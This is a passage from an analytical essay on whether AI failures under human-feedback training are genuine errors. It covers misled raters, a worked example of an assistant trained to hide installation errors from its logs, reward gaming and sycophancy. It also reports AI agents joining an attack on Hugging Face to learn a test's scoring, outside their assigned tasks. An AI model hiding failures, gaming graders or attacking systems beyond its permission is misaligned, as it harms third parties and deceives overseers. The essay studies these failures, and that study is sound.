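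The researchers also tested whether such beliefs affect real people's ratings. Some participants first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw neither. All then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and evened up the groups, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

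The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. So the study shows that beliefs about a system can shift ratings, but not that raters ordinarily get its abilities wrong. Nobody trained a car on these choices, so we don't know which group's ratings were better. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters how the current system behaves, and they warn that the examples must be representative. A developer who showed only the good drives would give raters a false belief about the system.

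### Would raters or developers notice?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that asking people to explain their ratings would catch their mistakes. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then justified their choices. Four times per person, the page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice in 91 per cent of cases. One participant had picked a rambling but roughly correct answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". The swap came after the choice, so it did not change any rating. But if people can sincerely defend an answer they rejected, explaining a choice is unlikely to show them that it was mistaken.

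Developers may not notice the errors either. Wu took a public collection of people's choices, reversed some of them at random and trained reward models on the result. Reversing about 16 per cent of the choices halved the average gap in score between better and worse answers for a small reward model, and for a larger one it took about 33 per cent. Yet the usual check is how often the reward model picks the answer that people picked, and reversing 10 per cent of the choices lowered that rate by less than one percentage point.

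Misinformed raters, however, tend to approve whatever looks right, presumably most often when a wrong answer is hard to tell from a right one. Such errors may be worse than random ones. When Wu reversed 30 per cent of the choices, all from the pairs that were hardest to separate, almost nothing useful remained in the scores, whereas the same number of reversals among the easiest pairs did little harm.

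### Can AI assistance reduce raters' errors?

If raters make mistakes because they lack time or knowledge, an AI system might supply what they are missing. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. More careful raters had already established which sentences were accurate. Ordinary raters, who could search the web, judged 75.1 per cent of the sentences correctly, and an AI fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, a majority vote of the raters was correct 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the fact-checker. Using the raters' vote for these sentences and the fact-checker's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

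Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the difficult sentences, raters who saw its verdict and reasoning did very well when the fact-checker was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and web page quotations did better than unaided raters when it was right (79.3 against 71.3 per cent), and no worse when it was wrong. Using this second group's majority vote for the difficult sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

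As in the comparison with the bottle, the quotations are like a chance to sniff the glass, since they let the rater form a belief from the facts, while the verdict is like another person's word about what is in it. But later, when raters from the same pool had more practice, they judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence reduced it.

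A broader test had less encouraging results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from more than 420 people on 1,886 questions, ranging from science and long stories to spotting deception. When one set of questions that was too easy for the AI was excluded, people's majority votes were right 49.9 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Combining the two raised accuracy only to 69.3 per cent, a gain that the study was far too small to confirm. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

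On the questions where the AI was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers with brief explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. Most of the gain came where the AI's answer was right, and the improvement where it was wrong was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The help therefore replaced some of their false beliefs with true ones, but did little to help them catch the AI's mistakes. This is a serious limitation if the assistant shares blind spots with the system people are rating, as Xu and colleagues warn it may. Their participants were not experts, though, and specialists might do better on the science questions.

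### Where nobody can check

All these error rates depend on an independent check, such as a program's official tests, a television's features, or the verdict of people with more time. The last kind of check also relies on human judgment and may contain mistakes. It is still useful because people who read a long passage carefully are looking for the same thing as those who read it in a hurry, and they have a better chance of finding it.

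Some ratings have no such check. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examines experts' ratings of AI answers about mental health. The intraclass correlation for how well an answer kept to proper boundaries was 0.087, where values near 1 mean that raters agree about which answers are better and values near 0 mean that scores depend almost entirely on who is rating. The experts disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. Averaging their scores would give a label that matches no expert's judgment, and a reward model trained on individual scores would learn the experts' personal approaches along with any real differences in quality.

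Asking the experts again would not reveal who was mistaken. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions to find items that people rate inconsistently, and this can expose a rater who has no settled preference. But a rater with a firm false belief will probably give the same rating twice, and so will one who wants something different from an answer than other raters do. Two experts may disagree about how a chatbot should reply to a suicidal person because they have different beliefs about what will keep that person alive, in which case at least one of them has made a factual error. If they agree about that but differ over how much a chatbot should respect the person's wish to be left alone, perhaps neither has. Their scores could be the same in both cases.

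## Can a false belief be told apart from an unusual desire in what people choose?

A single choice does not show whether someone has a false belief or an unusual desire. If a man drinks from a bottle of petrol, anyone watching would assume that he took it for gin, but he may know that it is petrol and want to drink it. In that case he is not mistaken about what he is drinking, and a Humean can criticise his desire only if drinking petrol frustrates other things he wants. An observer has to know what the man believes to tell which explanation is correct.

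Developers who train AI systems on people's choices have the same difficulty. If a choice rests on a false belief, they would do better to follow the person's informed preference. But if the choice expresses an unusual desire, correcting it would override what the person wants.

### What choices leave open

Economists and computer scientists have long tried to infer people's desires from their behaviour, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and explain that behaviour alone does not determine a person's desires, beliefs and patience together. Suppose a woman can be in any of S situations and has A possible actions in each. An observer who knows how often she takes each action in each situation has S(A − 1) independent numbers. By Rawat and Rust's count, a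 full explanation of her behaviour has 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A parameters. With ten situations and two actions, the observer would have to work out 211 parameters from 10 numbers.

A false belief is easier to tell apart from an unusual desire when we already know either what the person believes or what they want. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. If they do, where they aim their serves reveals how they think each serve affects their chances. Likewise, if we knew that the man believed the bottle contained gin, his drinking from it would be good evidence that he wanted gin.

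Someone who can decide which choices to offer can better tell a false belief from an unusual desire. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) adapts a method that first finds out what a person likes from choices between guaranteed outcomes, and then finds out what the person believes from bets. Suppose the man would rather have £100 than nothing. We offer him a choice between £100 if the bottle contains gin and a lottery ticket with a 70 per cent chance of £100. If he takes the bet on the bottle, he is at least 70 per cent confident that it contains gin, and by varying the lottery we can find out how confident he is. This works only if he values £100 equally whatever is in the bottle and chooses whichever option has the higher expected value. Nobody offers people such bets in ordinary life or in ordinary rating work.

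### Inferring beliefs and desires together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to infer desires and errors together from everyday behaviour. Earlier methods usually treated any departure from the best choice as random noise. If someone smokes every day but wishes she didn't, such a method may predict her smoking very well and still infer the wrong values.

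Their model describes a person walking round a small map to find somewhere to eat. It has variables for how much she likes each restaurant, how likely she thinks each is to be open, how randomly she acts, and whether she discounts delayed rewards hyperbolically, like the man who could not wait for his £100. If she does, she may or may not foresee that her preferences will change on the way. A computer program calculates how probable the observed walk would be under each combination of these variables, and then applies Bayes's rule:

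P(desires, beliefs, biases | walk) ∝ P(walk | desires, beliefs, biases) × P(desires, beliefs, biases).

The last term is the prior, which is how probable each combination seemed before anyone saw the walk. With the man and the bottle, only the prior can favor one combination over the other, because wanting gin and wanting petrol make it equally likely that he will drink.

A longer walk provides more evidence. Beth reaches a vegetarian café by a roundabout route, although a shorter one leads past a doughnut shop. She may have wanted to avoid temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop and settled for the café when she found the noodle shop closed. In the model, her route suggests that she likes noodles if she was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it gives no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

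Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain Beth's walk in their own words. Another 31 explained the walk of Alice, who sets out towards the café but ends up in the doughnut shop. For both walks, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest, and they included false beliefs.

In a further test, someone visited the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, because temptation could explain the doughnuts. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent said that she preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split given the reported margin of error of seven points. Even close agreement would show only that the model's inferences about people match those that other people make. Evans and colleagues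 accept this and call for other standards for judging such methods.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach to study language models' preferences in a repeated game. It allows for more possible flaws, including a tendency to repeat moves, planning only one step ahead, and occasional lapses. But the calculation takes for granted how the game works and how the partner plays. If a language model had a false belief about its partner, the method would presumably attribute the resulting moves to an unusual preference or to one of the listed flaws.

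### When a rater sees only part of what happened

People who rate AI systems often see only some of what a system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who sees logs of an AI assistant's work, forms beliefs about what happened, and tends to prefer the log with the higher expected value by her beliefs. Those beliefs may be any probabilities, however inaccurate. The developers then train the assistant as if she had seen everything.

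In their main example, the assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a set of tools for running programs on graphics chips. It can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose that installing CUDA works half the time, and that the possible outcomes are worth the following to the rater:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Driver installed, CUDA not attempted | 1 |
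| Both installed | 11 |
| CUDA fails, and the log reports it | −4 |
| CUDA fails, and the log is silent | −5 |

Then the assistant's two ways of attempting the installation are really worth

reporting errors: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5  
hiding errors: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.

When the log does not mention CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks the two equally likely, she values the silent log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, which is better than a reported failure. To her, hiding errors therefore seems to be worth

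0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5,

and training on her choices will produce an assistant that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which they define as behaviour that looks better to the rater than the best behaviour does, and makes her overestimate its value by more on average. The definition does not require that the system intend to deceive anyone.

With these values, the problem disappears if the rater thinks a silent log is more than five-sixths likely to conceal a failure. But suspicion can also lead training to favour a worse course. Suppose CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of installing, so the best course is to install the driver and stop, which is worth 1. A rater who is 90 per cent sure that silence conceals a failure will value the resulting log at −4.4. Attempting the installation and reporting the result is worth −2.5, but it looks better to her, so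 training favours it. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: the system does something worse to avoid looking bad. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best is not the best, and the best does not look best, at least one of these two faults must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

### When can developers recover what the rater wants?

If the developers know exactly what the rater sees and what she believes when she sees it, they can treat her choice as a judgment about what she thought had happened. Sometimes this is enough to find out what she wants, even if her beliefs are badly wrong.

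In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a silent log means either that a second program installed successfully or that the assistant never tried to install it. A silent success is worth 5 more to the rater than not trying. If she is 90 per cent confident that silence means success, she values the silent log at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 more than not trying. The developers can learn from her choices among other logs how much not trying is worth to her, so they can divide 4.5 by 0.9 to recover the true difference of 5.

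The same correction fails in the CUDA example. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Both kinds of success are worth 11 to the rater, but her choices reveal only the average value that she gives to the log. If she thinks the two kinds equally likely, her choices would be the same if success with errors hidden were worth 21 and success with errors reported were worth 1. Developers who adopted those values would calculate

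hiding errors: 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8  
reporting errors: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5,

and would train the assistant to hide errors. More choices between the same logs could not correct them. In general, as Lang and colleagues prove, the rater's choices fix the value of every course of events, apart from a constant added to all of them, only if any other change in those values would change the average value of some log.

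They tried the correction in four small simulations where ordinary training had produced the wrong behaviour. It led to the best behaviour in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck, because her choices did not determine the values there either.

### How good does a model of the rater's beliefs have to be?

Nobody forms a probability for every possible course of events, and developers could not write down all those probabilities if someone did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing a rater's beliefs by *features*, such as whether a program runs or has a security flaw. They recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers knew what the raters thought they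 saw, they could count the approval as support for grasping rather than hovering.

Suppose a woman rates computer programs by adding up the value of the features she believes each one has. She gives a working program +2, having missed a security flaw in it. If she misses every such flaw, the developers can't learn from her ratings how much she minds them, and a reward model that *favours* flawed programs could fit her ratings perfectly. But if she notices the flaw in an otherwise identical program and rates it −3, the flaw must be worth −5 to her, so the first program was really worth −3 too. The developers can then use her accurate rating to correct the mistaken one, provided they know which flaw she missed.

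Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if, given the ratings, it determines how much each outcome is worth. They also show that the model need not use the rater's own concepts, as long as it is complete and can reproduce both her ratings and the true worth of every outcome, whatever her values might be. For example, she may think of "tidy code" as one feature, while the model has separate features for short lines and clear names. This difference is harmless if her idea of tidiness is a weighted sum of the two, both in the programs themselves and in what she believes about them.

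Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large AI models to find suitable features. They present this as a preliminary idea and have not tested it. The model would have to represent both the flaws people miss and their failure to notice them, and developers would need some reason to trust the model.

Lang and colleagues prove that if a rater's choices would be enough to identify her values given correct assumptions about her beliefs, a small enough error in those assumptions causes only a small error in the inferred values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) has a related result about mistakes in the learning system's own estimate of what happened. These mistakes add an error to the inferred reward, separate from the error caused by having a limited number of comparisons.

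### Judging a clip by what comes next

A rater who sees a whole clip correctly may still judge it by what she expects to happen afterwards. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot on a grid and a person who wants it to reach treasure quickly. In clip A, the robot takes one step to the left edge, away from the treasure. In clip B, it takes two steps towards the treasure. Most people would choose B, but someone who thinks a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right might choose A as a short cut.

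The usual method in RLHF adds up the rewards within each clip and ignores what comes after it. If each step has a reward of −1, A scores −1 and B scores −2, so the method cannot explain why anyone with this goal would reliably prefer B. Another method measures how far each step falls short of the best possible one, but it assumes that the person knows how the grid works. When her false belief leads her to choose A, the learning system mistakes that belief for a desire and infers that she likes the left edge.

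Marklund and Van Roy propose adding a term for how well the person *expects* things to go after the clip ends. They call the total the bootstrapped return:

score of a clip = rewards within the clip + expected value of its last position.

Suppose the treasure is worth 10, and that after A it is five steps away along the grid, and after B two steps. Someone who knows that the grid has walls will score the clips

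A: −1 + (10 − 5) = 4  
B: −2 + (10 − 2) = 6.

Someone who believes the short cut exists expects to reach the treasure one step after A, so they give A a score of −1 + (10 − 1) = 8. The two people choose differently, but a learning system with separate terms for reward and expectation can infer that they have the same goal.

In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward from two artificial raters who compared pairs of clips of a robot. One rater believed that the robot could pass through walls. When the clips in each pair ended in different places, it took about 15,000 comparisons to reach reasonable accuracy. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the rater's expectations about what would come next cancelled out.

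The artificial raters chose by the same rule that the learning system assumed, but real people may not. The method does not in general recover the right goals from someone who has false beliefs and judges each step against the best one she thinks possible. It is also meant for false beliefs about what happens *after* a clip, not about what the clip itself shows. If the rater wrongly thinks that the robot hand has grasped the ball, for example, the system will still attribute her approval to the wrong thing.

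### Could simplicity settle the matter?

All these methods rely on assumptions about how people get from desires to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that collecting more behaviour and choosing the simplest explanation of it cannot replace such assumptions, even if the observer knows what a person would do in every situation.

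They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and irrationality. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose that a man buys gin every Friday and once pours himself petrol by mistake. At least four explanations fit everything he does:

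- He wants gin and is fairly good at getting what he wants, but he sometimes misjudges what is in a bottle.
- He wants only to do, at each moment, exactly what he does, and he never fails.
- He wants nothing, and would behave in the same way whatever he wanted.
- He wants to avoid gin, and he is as bad at getting what he wants as he is good at it on the first explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can work out the man's behaviour from the first explanation alone, so the shortest program for his behaviour is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for that explanation. The second and third explanations require little more than a program for his behaviour, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The fourth is the first with both his desires and his way of pursuing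 them reversed, so it is about as simple as the first. We therefore cannot determine whether he likes gin or hates it by choosing the simplest explanation.

They also conjecture, but have not proved, that the first explanation is probably more complex than the second and third, because it has to specify when he goes wrong and by how much. The whole argument depends on using a programming language that does not make one favoured explanation artificially short.

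Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that one cannot infer what ought to be from what is. For a Humean subjectivist the comparison is inexact, because what a man wants is a fact about him, even though his behaviour does not settle it. The second explanation also appears in Korsgaard's reading of Hume, on which the student who watches television must have wanted that most. A Humean who wants to call anyone mistaken has to reject this explanation, and since it fits what people do, the reason for rejecting it has to come from something other than their behaviour.

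Xing proves a similar result about the comparisons that developers collect for RLHF. Besides the values of two answers, a choice may depend on how much attention the rater pays to the difference between them, and on a default, which is a pull towards one answer whatever its value. Together these give

log odds of choosing A = attention × (value of A − value of B) + default.

If raters choose A about 73 per cent of the time, the log odds of choosing A are 1. This could be because A is better by 1 and there is no default (1 × 1 + 0 = 1), or because B is better by 2 and a default of 3 favours A (1 × (−2) + 3 = 1). Xing shows that developers cannot tell such explanations apart by using a larger reward model or collecting more comparisons of the same kind, unless they add some restriction on attention and defaults.

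### Asking people, and telling them the facts

People nevertheless regularly judge one another's desires and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and recommend stating them openly. Evans and colleagues, for example, assume in their model that people are more likely to choose what they expect to be better for them, which rules out the man who hates gin and pursues it by mistake.

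An observer could ask the man what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of self-reports, because even the order of questions can change what people say about their values, and people tend to overlook their own biases. But self-reports can still be informative. When a man says "I thought it was gin", he is usually right, and an observer who assumes only that he is sincere and knows his own mind learns something that watching him drink could not show.

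An observer can also correct the belief, as in Hume's fruit example, and see whether the choice changes. If someone tells both men that the bottle contains petrol, the one who wanted gin will put down his glass and the one who wanted petrol will go on drinking. Similarly, Lang and colleagues suggest showing raters more of what happened, or letting them question the AI system about it. Fully informed ratings cost more, so developers might combine a few of them with many cheaper ones.

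The test works only if somebody knows the facts and the person being tested takes them in. It can also destroy a desire that wasn't based on a mistake, like the love of tripe in Hubin's example. An AI system that chooses which facts to mention, and how, might also give people new desires while appearing to correct their mistakes.

Even then an observer needs a prior. Suppose that someone puts the odds at 10,000 to 1 that a man who drinks from the bottle has taken it for gin. She tells him that it is petrol, and he goes on drinking. She thinks that a man who wanted gin would do this once in 1,000 times, perhaps because he misheard, and that a man who wanted petrol would do it 95 times in 100. The second figure is 950 times the first, so the odds that he wants gin fall to

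10,000 / 950 ≈ 10.5 to 1.

She still thinks he is probably making a mistake. If she then has him smell the glass and he drinks again, and this was just as unlikely for a man who wanted gin, the odds become about 90 to 1 that he wants petrol. A Humean can accept her initial assumption that few people want petrol, because it doesn't imply that wanting petrol is wrong. But if she had assumed that *nobody* could want petrol, she would have kept concluding that he was mistaken, however often he smelled the glass and drank.

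## Which failures of AI systems trained on expressed preferences are genuine errors?

If the man with the bottle wants petrol, we can tell that he got what he wanted by looking only at his own desires. But an AI system's answer often has to serve several people who want different things. Suppose Leon asks a chatbot whether the last train stops at his village. It says yes, so he waits on the platform until midnight, and the train goes straight through. Leon wanted to get home. During the chatbot's training, a rater who preferred confident answers like this one mainly wanted to finish the day's ratings and get paid. The developers wanted customers to come back.

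A genuine error is a failure by the standard of someone's own desires together with the facts, so whether something counts as an error depends on whose desires we use. Waiting for that train was a mistake given Leon's desires, but the rater may have got exactly what she wanted. If the developers expected such ratings to produce a chatbot that customers would trust, they made a means-end error, since Leon now asks the stationmaster instead.

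It is less clear whether the chatbot made an error. A Humean can call the chatbot itself mistaken only if it has beliefs and desires, and people disagree about whether language models do. People who say that a chatbot "made a mistake" may mean only that it failed them, as a kettle that does not boil fails its owner without being wrong about anything.

The verdict on each kind of failure therefore depends on what the people involved want and believe.

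| Failure | A genuine error when | Whose error | Not an error when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false answer | Someone relies on it as true | The user's, and the developers' if they wanted accuracy | The user wanted a story or a guess |
| Flattery | The user wants an honest opinion and thinks this is one | The user's, and the developers' if they wanted honesty | The user knowingly wants praise |
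| Over-optimisation of a reward model | The developers wanted the score to bring about something else | The developers' | The score was all that anyone wanted |
| Influence on what people want | The new desire rests on a false belief, or defeats something the person cares about more | The user's | The new desires are informed and coherent |
| Faithful help with a harmful aim | The aim rests on a false belief, or the developers wanted the system to refuse | The user's or the developers' | The user is informed and the developers wanted it to help |

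### Confident false answers

Whether the train stops at Leon's village does not depend on what anyone wants, so a Humean and an objectivist can agree that the answer was false and that Leon based his choice on a false belief.

Language models often guess when they lack the answer to a question. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that on factual questions GPT-6.2 Astra did this 59 per cent of the time and GPT-6.2 Sol 55 per cent, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's "hallucination rate" covers only questions to which a model lacks the answer, so it is not the share of all answers that are false. GPT-6.2 Astra also gave more correct answers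 than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly. Out of every 100 questions, that leaves 42, and it guessed wrongly on 11 per cent of those, or about 5. Suppose another model also got 58 right but guessed on 59 per cent of the rest, which makes about 25 wrong answers. If a right answer is worth 1 to a user, a wrong one −1 and an admission of ignorance 0, the two models are worth

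the cautious model: 58 − 5 = 53  
the model that guesses: 58 − 25 = 33.

For someone at a pub quiz that does not penalise wrong answers, both are worth 58. So anyone can see that a guess was false, but how much that matters depends on what the user wants.

The same goes for whether a system ought to guess at all. If a right answer is worth 1, silence 0 and a wrong answer −c, then a guess that has a probability p of being right is worth p − c(1 − p). This is more than 0 only if

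p > c / (1 + c).

At the quiz there is no penalty for a wrong answer (c is 0), so any guess is worth making. For Leon, a wrong answer meant a night on a bench, whereas if the chatbot had told him nothing, he could have looked at the timetable. If c was 9 for him, the chatbot should have answered only if it was more than 90 per cent likely to be right. A chatbot that is right 60 per cent of the time would therefore serve the quiz player well but Leon badly.

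Leon would also have been better off if the chatbot had said it was guessing, because he could then have weighed the answer for himself. A confident guess also gives users a false belief about how reliable the answer is. This can do harm even when the answer is true, because they learn to check less next time. If raters cannot check the facts, like those in the studies of misled raters, developers who train on their approval should expect a confident tone to earn high scores whether or not it is justified.

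### Flattery

AI researchers use the word *sycophancy* for a system's tendency to tell people what they would like to hear, by praising their work or agreeing with their opinions. A sycophantic response need not misstate any plain fact. Suppose Ines shows a chatbot the first chapter of her novel and it calls the chapter gripping. For a Humean, whether this is an error depends on what she wanted from the chatbot.

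If a writer wants to know whether her chapter is ready for a publisher, and takes a chatbot's praise for an honest opinion, she has a false belief about the praise. She would stop valuing it if she found out that the chatbot praises every chapter. Sending off the manuscript because of the praise would also be a poor way to get published. If instead she has just had her tenth rejection, knows that the chatbot will be kind about anything, and asks it to cheer her up, she gets what she wanted and nobody has made an error.

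Many people fall somewhere in between. Ines may want praise mainly for the pleasure, but enjoy it only because she thinks it is sincere. Her pleasure is real, but it depends on a false belief, as does the man's longing for the fruit in Hume's example. We can apply Hume's test by telling her how the chatbot responds to everyone's chapters and seeing whether she still wants its praise.

The case is harder for a Humean when someone would rather not know the truth. Suppose Ines asks a friend to set up the chatbot so that it always praises her, and not to remind her of this later. She eventually forgets and believes the praise. Her belief is false, but she once wanted to have it and might be sorry to lose it now. Williams would appeal to her general interest in getting the facts right, but she probably has no such interest when it comes to her writing. Sobel would discount her desire for the praise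 because she has a false idea of what it is. But if she wants above all to feel confident, the praise gives her what she wants, and a Humean who counts every final desire can find nothing wrong until she acts on her false belief by paying a printer for 2,000 copies.

Developers cannot distinguish these cases from ratings alone. The woman who believes the praise and the woman who only wants cheering up may both give it five stars, and a reward model trained on those stars has no information about which of them was mistaken. Measuring how often a system praises bad work is not enough either, because the test leaves out what people were asking for. Some researchers treat flattery as a taste like any other. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend or in line with their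 values. One of those papers listed "sycophantic" among the preferences to be satisfied, alongside "humorous" and "concise". A Humean has no objection to that if the users know what they have chosen. The problem arises when a developer trains one chatbot on everybody's ratings, because people who want an honest reader then get the flattery that other people enjoyed.

### Pushing a score too far

Developers *over-optimise* a reward model when they train a system so hard on its scores that the scores keep rising while the answers get worse by the standard the developers care about. This can happen even if no rater made a mistake. Suppose raters compare one-paragraph and two-paragraph answers and correctly find the longer ones more useful. The reward model extends the pattern and adds a point for every further paragraph.

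| Length of answer | Worth to readers | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 paragraph | 3 | 3 |
| 2 paragraphs | 4 | 4 |
| 3 paragraphs | 3 | 5 |
| 4 paragraphs | 0 | 6 |
| 5 paragraphs | −5 | 7 |

The scores are exactly right for the answers the raters saw. But if the developers train the system to maximize its score, it will write five paragraphs and waste everyone's time.

The developers wanted useful answers and chose high scores as a means to them. They made Hume's second error because they falsely believed that high scores would continue to go with useful answers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives a well-known example from the racing game CoastRunners. An AI system trained to maximise its score went round in circles, collecting a high score without finishing the race. Gabriel warns that even if a proxy is almost right, the outcome that scores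 best on it may be disastrous by the standard people care about.

Developers who know that a reward model is only roughly right, and stop training before its flaws make the answers worse, make no such error, because an imperfect means may be the best they have. Some developers may not want useful answers for their own sake. If a company cares only about how long people stay on its website, and five-paragraph answers keep them there longer, the training achieved what the company wanted. The company made no mistake, though its customers can complain that it failed them.

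A system whose own end is a high score makes no error in pursuing one. Training on a score does not prove that a system has this end, or any other. But hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) seem to have had a similar end in July 2026, when they took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing their cybersecurity skills and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concludes that the agents seemed to join the attack mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

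METR also found that the agents were wrong about the scoring. They could already produce passing answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. If the agents wanted only to pass, much of their work was pointless, and they made an ordinary Humean means-end error. But correcting it would not have helped OpenAI, since agents with accurate beliefs would have cheated successfully and sooner. The agents do not seem to have misunderstood what OpenAI wanted either, because some recognised in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks. In this respect, they were more like Nero than Oedipus. This account of their motives is somewhat uncertain, since METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

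OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, describes a test that the company built in response. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement by OpenAI's standard, but it does not show that the newer model has fewer false beliefs. The newer model may instead have different aims or give more weight to its instructions. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentator's review of GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, 2026), suggests that the problem persisted in a later model. It describes that model as very good at going after "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user intended. This is one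 writer's impression, not a measurement, but it describes the same kind of failure, in which a system does well by the grader's standard and badly by the user's.

### When a system changes what people want

In all these cases, somebody wanted something and did not get it. A system can also earn approval by changing what people want, so that they like what it gives them. Suppose that a listener would rate folk songs at 8 and dance music at 3. A streaming service could play her folk songs all year. Or it could play dance music until her taste changes, after which she would rate dance music at 10 and folk songs at 2. If the developers measure the service by her ratings in December, then

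playing folk songs all year earns 8  
changing her taste earns 10,

so training on these ratings will favour changing her taste. By the tastes she has in January, she would do much better with folk songs, which are worth 8 to her, than with dance music, which is worth 3.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related danger. An assistant that earns rewards for many kinds of task would have an incentive to persuade its user to ask for the ones it can most easily do well.

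The listener has made no obvious mistake. She enjoys dance music and may have no false beliefs about it. If she thinks she discovered it by herself, she is wrong, but she might still enjoy it after learning what the service did. Her new taste may also fit everything else she cares about. Neither of Hume's errors applies to her, and her desires are consistent.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets. They draw on research in psychology and economics to claim that people form their preferences partly by interacting with tools, media and each other. Their example is video recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in one weekend. They also distinguish layers of preference, from passing wants and practical goals to the commitments that make up a person's identity and the abstract values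 people share across cultures.

These layers give a Humean grounds for criticism. If the new fan has an exam on Monday and cares far more about becoming a nurse than about any singer, she has defeated something that matters more to her, as the traveller to Alaska did by overpaying for his flight. A Humean can say that without claiming that nursing is worthier than pop music. But the criticism depends on the deeper commitment staying in place. If a system changed her passing wants, goals and commitments together, so that she no longer wished to be a nurse, her own attitudes would support the criticism less and less.

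Kanwal and Tran want developers to make sure that people's values develop coherently, on good information, within limits on manipulation, and in ways that people endorse on reflection and that leave them able to act when they are uncertain. A Humean can readily accept the demands for coherence and good information. The demand for endorsement is harder to use, because the influence that changed what a person wants may also have changed what she endorses. To set limits on manipulation that involves no false belief, a Humean has to find someone who objects to it, and often the person herself objected beforehand. If the listener wanted in January to keep her taste for folk songs, or wanted nobody to tamper with her tastes, she had a reason to avoid the service. By December she may be glad she used it. Humeans who count only present desires have to give different answers in January and in December,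 as with the man who cannot decide between £50 and £100.

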